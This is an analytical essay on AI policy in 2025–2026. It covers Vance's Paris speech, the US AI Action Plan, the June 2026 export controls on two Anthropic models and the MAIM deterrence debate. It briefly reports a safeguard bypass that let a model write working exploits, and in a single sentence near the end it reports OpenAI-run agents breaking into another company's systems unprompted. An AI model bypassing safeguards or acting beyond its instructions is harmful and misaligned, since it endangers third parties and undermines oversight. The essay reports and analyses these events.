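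Then AI shares fell in July, and the fund's bets against software companies lost money in the same weeks. CNBC's David Faber reported on July 30 that the fund was urgently trying to raise cash to satisfy its banks (*Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, 2026). It sold nearly all its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a large discount, just before some of them recovered. Aschenbrenner kept his private holdings, including a stake in Anthropic. He returned to the market in August with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*. He had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares before they fell again in October (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*).

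The fund's losses are very weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027. The data centres that Aschenbrenner predicted are being built, and debt ruined the fund. The fund does bear on his motives, because "Situational Awareness" forecast trillions of dollars of spending on chips and power, and he then bought shares in the companies that would receive it. That is a reason to check his figures carefully, although it also suggests that he believed them. The collapse is also a warning about timing. An investor with the right general idea lost most of a fortune within weeks because he could not afford to wait, and a government that reorganised its AI industry around a date in 2027 would also be betting heavily on that date.

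## The 2025 Paris speech and America's AI Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, two months after a congressional commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach to other governments at a summit in Paris on February 11, and the White House published the plan in July. The speech and the plan both put winning ahead of safety and promised developers fewer rules. In June 2026, however, the administration barred an American company from giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone.

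### Vance's speech

The Paris meeting was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Its French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, so the title no longer mentioned safety even before Vance spoke. Vance said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, and that AI would stay free of ideological bias and create jobs. In his best-known line, reproduced in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

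Vance complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that its privacy law, the GDPR, burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He said he had heard that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America would not accept this. He also wanted European countries to produce more reliable power, because AI needs a lot of it.

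He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, and advised governments to check whether such rules would help the public or just the company (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). Critics of the 2023 extinction statement had said something similar about licensing. Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He conceded that safety concerns had not all disappeared, but said governments had to focus on the opportunity.

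Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris that week, thought the concession mattered. In his *Emergency blog post*, written at the airport, he guessed that Vance would accept light regulation aimed at the most extreme risks. He also noted Vance's promise to protect American AI and chips from theft, and predicted that the term "security" would outlast "safety" because it was less ideological. Within three days, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

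### The two countries that did not sign

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

The British government gave a nearly opposite reason. It said it agreed with much of the statement but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Five months later, a minister repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street also denied that its refusal had anything to do with the American one, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute,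 a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

Britain's official explanation for not signing the Paris statement is plausible, since its AI diplomacy had centered on extreme risks and the statement contained little about them. But governments often sign vague statements they mostly agree with, and Britain signed two other agreements at the summit. Refusing this one did Britain little harm and meant the United States was not alone in refusing.

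### What changed, and what explains it

Vance's admirers credited him with a turning point. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published on the day of the speech by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said he had "reset the global dialogue". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". Several governments did change course around that time, but mostly for other reasons, judging by the dates and the records.

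| Date | Change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2025 | The European Commission drops its AI Liability Directive | Deadlock and worries about competitiveness in Europe |
| February 14, 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | British growth policy, and probably Trump's election |
| June 3, 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Trump's election |
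| November 19, 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Worries about competitiveness, with American pressure as a second cause |

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI products. The Commission dropped it in a work programme adopted the same day Vance spoke, so his speech can't have caused the decision. The stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" among those who had to approve it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the German legislator Axel Voss, who blamed pressure from industry lobbyists. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that Trump had influenced the decision and said the aim was to cut bureaucracy (Dataconomy, 2025). European leaders were already publicly calling for less bureaucracy. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris summit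 that "we have to cut red tape", and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed, although DW notes that he defended regulation as a source of trust. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had criticised the burden of EU technology law the previous September, two months before Trump won.

The British case is harder to separate from American politics. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presents the new name as a move to align with Washington. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced it in Munich three days after the speech, and Axios (2025) had heard about it a day earlier. But the announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic. Officials are unlikely to have arranged all of that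 in three days. The government's January growth plan for AI had barely mentioned safety, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

One sentence in the British announcement does sound as if it was written with Washington in mind. It says the institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which were Vance's complaints. British officials had had three months since Trump's win in November to work out what his administration would dislike. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is largely true, since Sunak had set up the institute to test for extreme risks.

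In the United States, the election is enough to explain the name change. In late 2024, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte proposed removing "safety" from the American institute's name (MacKenzie, *UK AI Safety Institute eliminates safety from its name*). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did so, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Yet the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists tasks for the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that include testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, under voluntary agreements with their developers. CAISI would also assess Chinese models, as it did with Kimi K3 in 2026, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns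 for AI safeguards, treated the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Both institutes therefore kept most of their technical work on extreme risks. Officials' justification for this work changed more. In 2023 governments justified testing as protection against a catastrophe that might threaten everyone, but by mid-2025 London and Washington were justifying it as protection against criminals and hostile states.

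### "Winning the Race"

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared on July 23 under the title "Winning the Race". Its main drafter on the White House staff was Dean Ball, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, and its launch took place at an event hosted by a technology forum and the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-presents. The plan contains more than 90 actions for federal agencies, by the count of Hujber (2025), under three pillars:

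1. Accelerate AI innovation, by removing regulations, encouraging open models, and getting businesses and the government to use AI.
2. Build American AI infrastructure, by speeding up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants.
3. Lead in international AI diplomacy and security, by exporting American AI to allies, enforcing controls on chips, and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

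The first page of America's AI Action Plan quotes Vance's warning in Paris about "paralyzing" a promising technology. His speech was clearly taken up here, but only by colleagues who were already working on the plan when he gave it. The introduction adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This makes the race partly a competition for customers, and it does not require assuming that one country will reach AGI first and keep a permanent lead. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

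The plan also says more about the dangers of AI than its title suggests. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems, and on making them resist attacks. It argues that the armed forces can't trust a model where lives are at stake if nobody can predict what it will do, so research on control would let the government use AI more.

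Under America's AI Action Plan, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan says risks found in American models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have. It also calls for CAISI to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. Other actions would prepare emergency teams for failures of AI systems and create security standards to protect data centres against the most capable state hackers.

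The biosecurity section is the plan's strictest. It would require every institution that receives federal research funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. The plan calls for enforcement and explicitly rejects relying on promises. This helps explain why some AI safety advocates gave the plan qualified support, which Just Security found surprising.

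But the plan contains no comparable requirement for AI developers. It sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous and doesn't say what should happen if one fails a test. The companies at Seoul had at least promised to set their own thresholds. The plan also says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

### What the companies had asked for

The White House invited public comment before it wrote the plan and received more than 10,000 responses, including submissions from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2025. Comparing the two companies' main requests with the plan gives some idea of who influenced whom.

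| Request | Company | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| More electricity and faster permits for data centres | Both | A whole pillar |
| Government testing of models for national security risks | Anthropic; OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership | Testing by CAISI in partnership with developers |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Better enforcement, and new controls on parts of chipmaking machines |
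| Federal protection from state AI laws | OpenAI | Limits on federal funds for states with burdensome rules |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI | No provision |

The agreement on electricity is weak evidence of corporate influence, because Trump already wanted what the companies asked for. He had declared a national energy emergency on January 20, weeks before they wrote. The plan gave OpenAI nothing on copyright, where the company had the most to gain. On state laws, OpenAI got less than it wanted because the plan says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" laws that don't unduly restrict innovation.

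Outside advice is more likely to have made a difference on testing. The administration disliked the word "safety" and could easily have closed the American institute, but instead gave it a larger job. However, Anthropic was only one of many supporters who had wanted to keep the institute, including other companies and members of both parties in Congress.

The plan's language probably influenced the companies more than they influenced it. Trump's order of January 23 had already made American dominance the goal, so anyone who submitted advice in March knew which arguments would appeal to him. OpenAI presented much of its advice as a way to beat China. Once the plan was out, executives praised it in the same terms. In a collection of reactions published by The American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praised its "clear" mission "to win the AI race". Such praise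 doesn't show who influenced whom, because most companies would welcome fewer rules whoever proposed them.

### From state laws to export controls

For the next ten months the administration mostly did what the plan's title and first pages had promised. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that lets the attorney general sue states over AI laws and ties some federal funding to those laws. The law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) describes the order as putting the Action Plan into operation, but it was more aggressive towards the states than the plan. Many members of Congress, including Republicans, had opposed an earlier draft, and Morrison Foerster (2025) found that the final version limited which state laws Congress should override.

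The December order also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a single national framework. In March 2026, the administration published its legislative recommendations, in which it asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

The emphasis changed in June. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May while officials disagreed about how far the order should go. The order that Trump signed on June 2 set up a voluntary process for the most capable models. Developers can give the government secure access to test a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days.

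Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much stronger step. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), an American company, which CNN identified as Amazon, told the government it had found a way around those safeguards. The concern was that a user could then get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was.

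Lutnick responded with an "is-informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs a licence for particular exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter rested partly on a rule against exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence. For the first time, the Commerce Department treated the model itself as a controlled item and treated letting someone use it as an export. The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users.

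On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI said it would, at the government's request, first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, and the company began restoring access on July 1.

These actions are difficult to reconcile with the Action Plan's first and third pillars. For nearly three weeks the government had effectively decided who could use an American product. The Action Plan had also warned that failing to supply other countries with American AI would be "an unforced error" that pushed them towards rivals, and the June letter cut off allies along with everyone else. Critics said the cutoff gave Chinese developers valuable time. The actions fit better with the plan's pages on national security risks, which singled out cyberattacks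 and called for the government to test for them, but did not propose withdrawing a model that people were already using.

The main change between March and June was in what the models could do. The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* similarly suggests that their growing sophistication prompted the departure from a "light touch". A grudge may have played some part, because the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But that would not explain why officials also asked OpenAI to limit its release. It is also not obvious that Amazon was trying to damage a competitor of the kind Vance had in mind, since Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

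### Licensing, or something like it

The June 2 order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Analysts with different politics have also used the word "licensing". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), written for companies that follow political risk, warns that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

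The terms on which Anthropic got its models back are the best evidence for this view. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models" and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Lutnick also wrote publicly that his staff had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as a licensing authority would.

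OpenAI received only a request, but it had a strong reason to agree because it had seen a competitor withdraw its two most advanced models two weeks earlier. If the threat of having to withdraw a model is enough to make developers wait for the government's consent, it makes little difference to them that the process is officially voluntary.

The administration can point out in its defence that no published rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The June 12 letter concerned two models and a specific flaw, and the department withdrew it within three weeks. So the denial is accurate about the text of the order, but it is misleading about how a leading American lab could release a new model in the summer of 2026.

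An ordinary licensing law would also give companies some protections they lacked that summer, such as published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders could not tell what a developer had to do to satisfy them or what would happen if it refused. OpenAI said this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". Altman, who had proposed licences for powerful models to the Senate in 2023, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he disliked the government picking his customers.

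## "Superintelligence Strategy" and deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, a few weeks after Vance's speech in Paris, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

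Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" as an attempt at doctrine. They wanted to settle in advance how states should act in a kind of crisis that nobody had yet faced. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and had deliberately left remedies out of its 2023 extinction statement. Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned Congress about China in 2021, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time, a company that supplies training data.

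### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, and making more chips at home to reduce dependence on Taiwan. Deterrence deals with rival states. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, is one of the idea's main critics, and he calls it the linchpin of the approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

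Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. They fear it could put one state far ahead of the others within months, or produce an AI that nobody controls. A rival that expected one would start with espionage and covert interference, such as secretly degrading a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on power plants and data centres.

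To keep sabotage from turning into war, the paper recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke them and develop ways to inspect each other's data centres. It also recommends building the data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The paper rejects three other strategies: leaving AI developers alone, imposing a moratorium, and having one country seek a monopoly on superintelligence. The third is roughly the Manhattan Project that a congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. Hendrycks and his co-authors agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give its owner decisive power, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because they expect China to try to stop the United States from gaining that power.

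MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that "Superintelligence Strategy" argues both that states will behave this way by default and that they should make the arrangement more stable. Someone can accept the prediction and still think the recommendation would make things worse.

### What has to be true

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) responded to the critics and explained more of the reasoning, which depends on five premises.

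1. Rivals can see a dangerous project coming. The biggest data centres are hard to hide and most labs have lax security, although AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that spies could miss a breakthrough in algorithms.
2. They regard the project as a threat to their survival. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.
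3. They can disable it cheaply. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment from fragile supply chains, and protecting it all would slow the developer down.
4. They can make the threat believed. The developer has to expect that a rival really would act, even at the risk of retaliation.
5. They can contain the escalation. Each side has to recognise a limited attack as limited, and stop before the exchange becomes a war.

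Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the probability of a similar chain of events, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can consider each step more likely than not and still consider the whole chain unlikely.

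### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose country B is watching an AI project in country A, and B's analysts rate the project's capability at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Past some threshold on that scale, A will soon be able to dominate B. If the project has passed the threshold and B does nothing, B loses 100 units of whatever it values. An attack has a 75 percent chance of stopping the project, but B loses 30 units to retaliation and risk of war whether or not the attack works.

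Let *p* be the chance that the project has already passed the threshold.

- Expected loss from waiting: 100 × *p*
- Expected cost of striking: 30 + (0.25 × 100 × *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is 40 percent, and B does better to strike when *p* is higher. In the table below, the project stays at 50 and only B's beliefs about the threshold change.

| Where B thinks the threshold is | Chance that A has passed it | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of striking | B's choice |
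|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 0% | 0 | 30 | Wait |
| Anywhere from 40 to 80, all equally likely | 25% | 25 | 36.25 | Wait |
| Anywhere from 40 to 60, all equally likely | 50% | 50 | 42.5 | Strike |
| Exactly 45 | 100% | 100 | 55 | Strike |

Uncertainty can lead B to make either mistake. If the threshold is really 55, B in the third row attacks a project that is still harmless. If it is really 45, B in the second row leaves a dangerous project alone.

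B's loss from carrying out sabotage matters just as much. If a cyberattack could achieve the same result at a loss of 5 units instead of 30, B would do better to strike whenever *p* was above about 7 percent. A smaller loss therefore makes the threat easier to believe, but it also gives a state more reason to act on thin evidence. Hendrycks could fairly reply that a mistake is less dangerous with a cyberattack, which might ruin a training run, than with a missile strike, which might start a war.

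The calculation leaves out B's option to wait a month and look again, which favours patience. It also leaves out A's response. A knows that B is making this calculation, so A has a reason to hide the project or even attack first.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAD depended on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

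V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here, I is the cost of acting, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can fire back, and D is the damage if it does fire back. If I is 10 and π is one half, then to justify attacking first, the prize must be worth at least 120 when D is 100, and at least 1,020 when D is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make attacking first less attractive.

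In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, the severity of a disaster, D, drops out of the formula. Nobody can credibly threaten a second strike, and a state that holds back is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival's AI. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore makes neither side more careful. MAIM can be read as an attempt to restore a penalty for racing.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that sabotage is much of a penalty. They argued that a state which stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, while a state that races might avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money and time protecting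 its data centres and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking anyone. This is a reasonable answer, but it describes a much weaker deterrent than the name "mutual assured" malfunction implies.

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM inverts MAD. The Cold War balance held because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference. They describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also say that sabotage can deter even if no one proves who did it, because a developer fears losing the project either way.

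The Iranian comparison fits better but is less reassuring. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Because China and the United States both have them, the argument for deterrence by sabotage depends much more on the fifth premise, that states can contain escalation.

### The other objections

Critics at RAND also doubted that the threat of sabotage was credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Their argument is more convincing for delaying a project than for stopping one permanently, and every new data centre makes sabotage harder.

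There is also no obvious moment at which to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that a deterrent need not be precise. Nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. But the automation of research is gradual, which makes it harder to recognise than an attack that blacks out a country. The twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is well short of fully autonomous research, yet a rival that waits for full automation may act too late. Delaney adds that a country could cross the line in steps too small to provoke anyone.

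The dispute about how fast AI will advance is similar. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Mazarr makes the opposite objection to Abecassis. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would threaten a rival with total defeat. MAIM works best if AI advances fast enough to frighten a government but slowly enough for it to act.

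Mazarr and his colleagues thought the worst problem was instability. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity. They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive act, and that the race itself creates the danger, with or without MAIM.

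Governments that adopted MAIM would plan attacks on each other's companies and tell each other about the plans, which goes further than describing an existing danger. This might prevent misunderstandings, or it might make an attack easier to order.

The strategy's nonproliferation and deterrence goals also conflict over how secure AI labs should be. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage needs labs whose security is strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A company protecting its model weights from ordinary theft could unintentionally move the two countries toward that situation.

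### Did it dismiss a moratorium too quickly?

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a halt to AI development "aspirational, but not a viable plan". One forum critique, *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, finds it odd to dismiss a peaceful agreement as unrealistic while accepting hacking, blackmail and attacks on power plants as normal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might choose a moratorium out of self-interest, without trusting each other's good intentions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race, and suggests these dangers could create conditions for rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation.

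Hendrycks and Khoja answer that wary governments won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. They see deterrence as a way to reach such a halt, since states that can already watch and damage each other's projects have a reason to negotiate inspections. On this view, MAIM comes before an agreement and later helps enforce it.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* supports part of each side's case. It models two rivals that can obey a deal, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe discouraged some cheating, but only the risk of detection discouraged states from cheating to reach AGI first, which favours Hendrycks and Khoja. Verification became a weaker deterrent in the model as AGI came to seem imminent, because little time would remain to punish a cheat. That is a reason to build the means of inspection now, before anyone needs to threaten an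 attack. The paper recommends starting with domestic registers of computing power, licences and audits, because a government must be able to monitor its own AI industry before it can prove anything about it to a rival.

If the lack of verification rules out a moratorium, it also counts against the more stable forms of MAIM, which need many of the same inspections. The paper's contrast between a naive halt and a realistic deterrent is therefore too sharp. *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, combines a delay with deterrence. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

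### Who has taken it up

The term MAIM is odd enough that its spread is easy to trace. Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced it to general readers in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, and the Center for AI Safety urged policymakers to put the strategy into action. The Washington Examiner used most of the name in a headline, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. Researchers at several institutes wrote replies, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cited the debate in October 2026. People who rejected the proposal also began to discuss AI and war in its terms.

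Much of this discussion appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. It published both Arnold's criticism and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja.

In early 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. The American plan of July 2025 asked intelligence agencies to study foreign frontier projects, which MAIM would require, but it did not threaten to sabotage those projects.

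Either country may be preparing such attacks in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals' technology and plan to disrupt it as part of their job. But a plan can deter rivals only if they know about it, so a government that adopted the doctrine would have to tell them. Public silence is therefore stronger evidence that a government has not adopted the doctrine than it would be for most military plans.

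### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses MAIM's central advice. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then to make such attacks pointless by dispersing, hiding and protecting their data centres. Karl Mueller, another of the original critics, makes a similar argument in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which puts the resilience of America's AI industry ahead of winning the race.

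Promises are hard to rely on because superintelligence might free its owner from having to keep them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not dominate them even if it gained the power to do so. Delaney suggests an unusual method: instructing American AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.

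In September 2026 RAND published a broader strategy called "Freedom of Action". "Freedom of Action" compares seven pure strategies, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
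| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test models and get ready to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own work above set thresholds, and prevent or destroy foreign programmes that go further |
| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

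RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), a presentation by Matt Chessen, recommends none of these strategies for now, because each rests on unresolved assumptions and committing too early or too late would close off options. It calls for the United States to fund measures that would be useful under several of them, including ways to monitor computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, AI safety research, and emergency plans.

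MAIM assumes that one country could gain a decisive advantage and that it is possible to suppress a rival's programme. RAND leaves both questions open. If either assumption is wrong, the case for threatening sabotage is much weaker. RAND's version of deterrence is also stricter than MAIM, because the United States would have to stop its own frontier work first. Under MAIM, each country may keep developing AI as long as its rivals can see what it is doing and could still interfere.

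Funding does not obviously explain the disagreement. The RAND centre behind the new strategy receives gifts from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded the Center for AI Safety. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

Keeping every option open is expensive, and it works better for some options than others. A country can put off building shelters or speeding up research, but it has to warn its rivals in advance. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, thought Washington was mostly following the seventh strategy, acceleration, and spending almost nothing on the equivalent of seatbelts and brakes. He seems right about the spending, though the June export controls on two of his company's models show that the government was willing to brake at least once.

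## How AI deployment and attribution differ from nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named their doctrine after nuclear deterrence, but most of the sabotage they described would be hacking. Writing about AI and war often compares AI to nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and both comparisons carry assumptions that fit AI badly. Some of these assumptions concern deployment (who puts a technology into use and when), and others concern attribution (establishing who is responsible for an act with enough confidence to respond to it). Neither Cold War deterrence nor cyber doctrine offers a ready response to incidents like the one in July 2026, when several hundred AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems without being told to.

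| | Nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds them | Governments | Governments, criminals and firms that sell hacking tools | A small number of companies |
| Who deploys them | Heads of government, through their armed forces | Spies, soldiers and criminal gangs | The developer first, then its customers, then anyone if the weights are public |
| What a rival can observe | Silos, submarines, bombers and test explosions | Usually nothing until the intrusion comes to light | Data centres, chip purchases and released models |
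| What marks a threshold | A test explosion | Deaths or physical damage, though states disagree on the details | Test results, which the developer holds |
| How fast they spread | Nine countries in about 80 years | Weeks, once a tool leaks | Immediately for published weights, months for rivals who have to catch up |
| Who answers for their use | The state that owns them | A state or gang, if a government decides to name it | The user, the developer or nobody, since the law is unsettled |

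### Weapons that governments own and rivals can count

Governments own every known nuclear weapon. Nine countries have about 12,187 warheads, according to Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), which covered a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Heads of government decide whether to fire them. A country under nuclear attack would therefore know that it was dealing with another state, even if that state had lost control of its forces.

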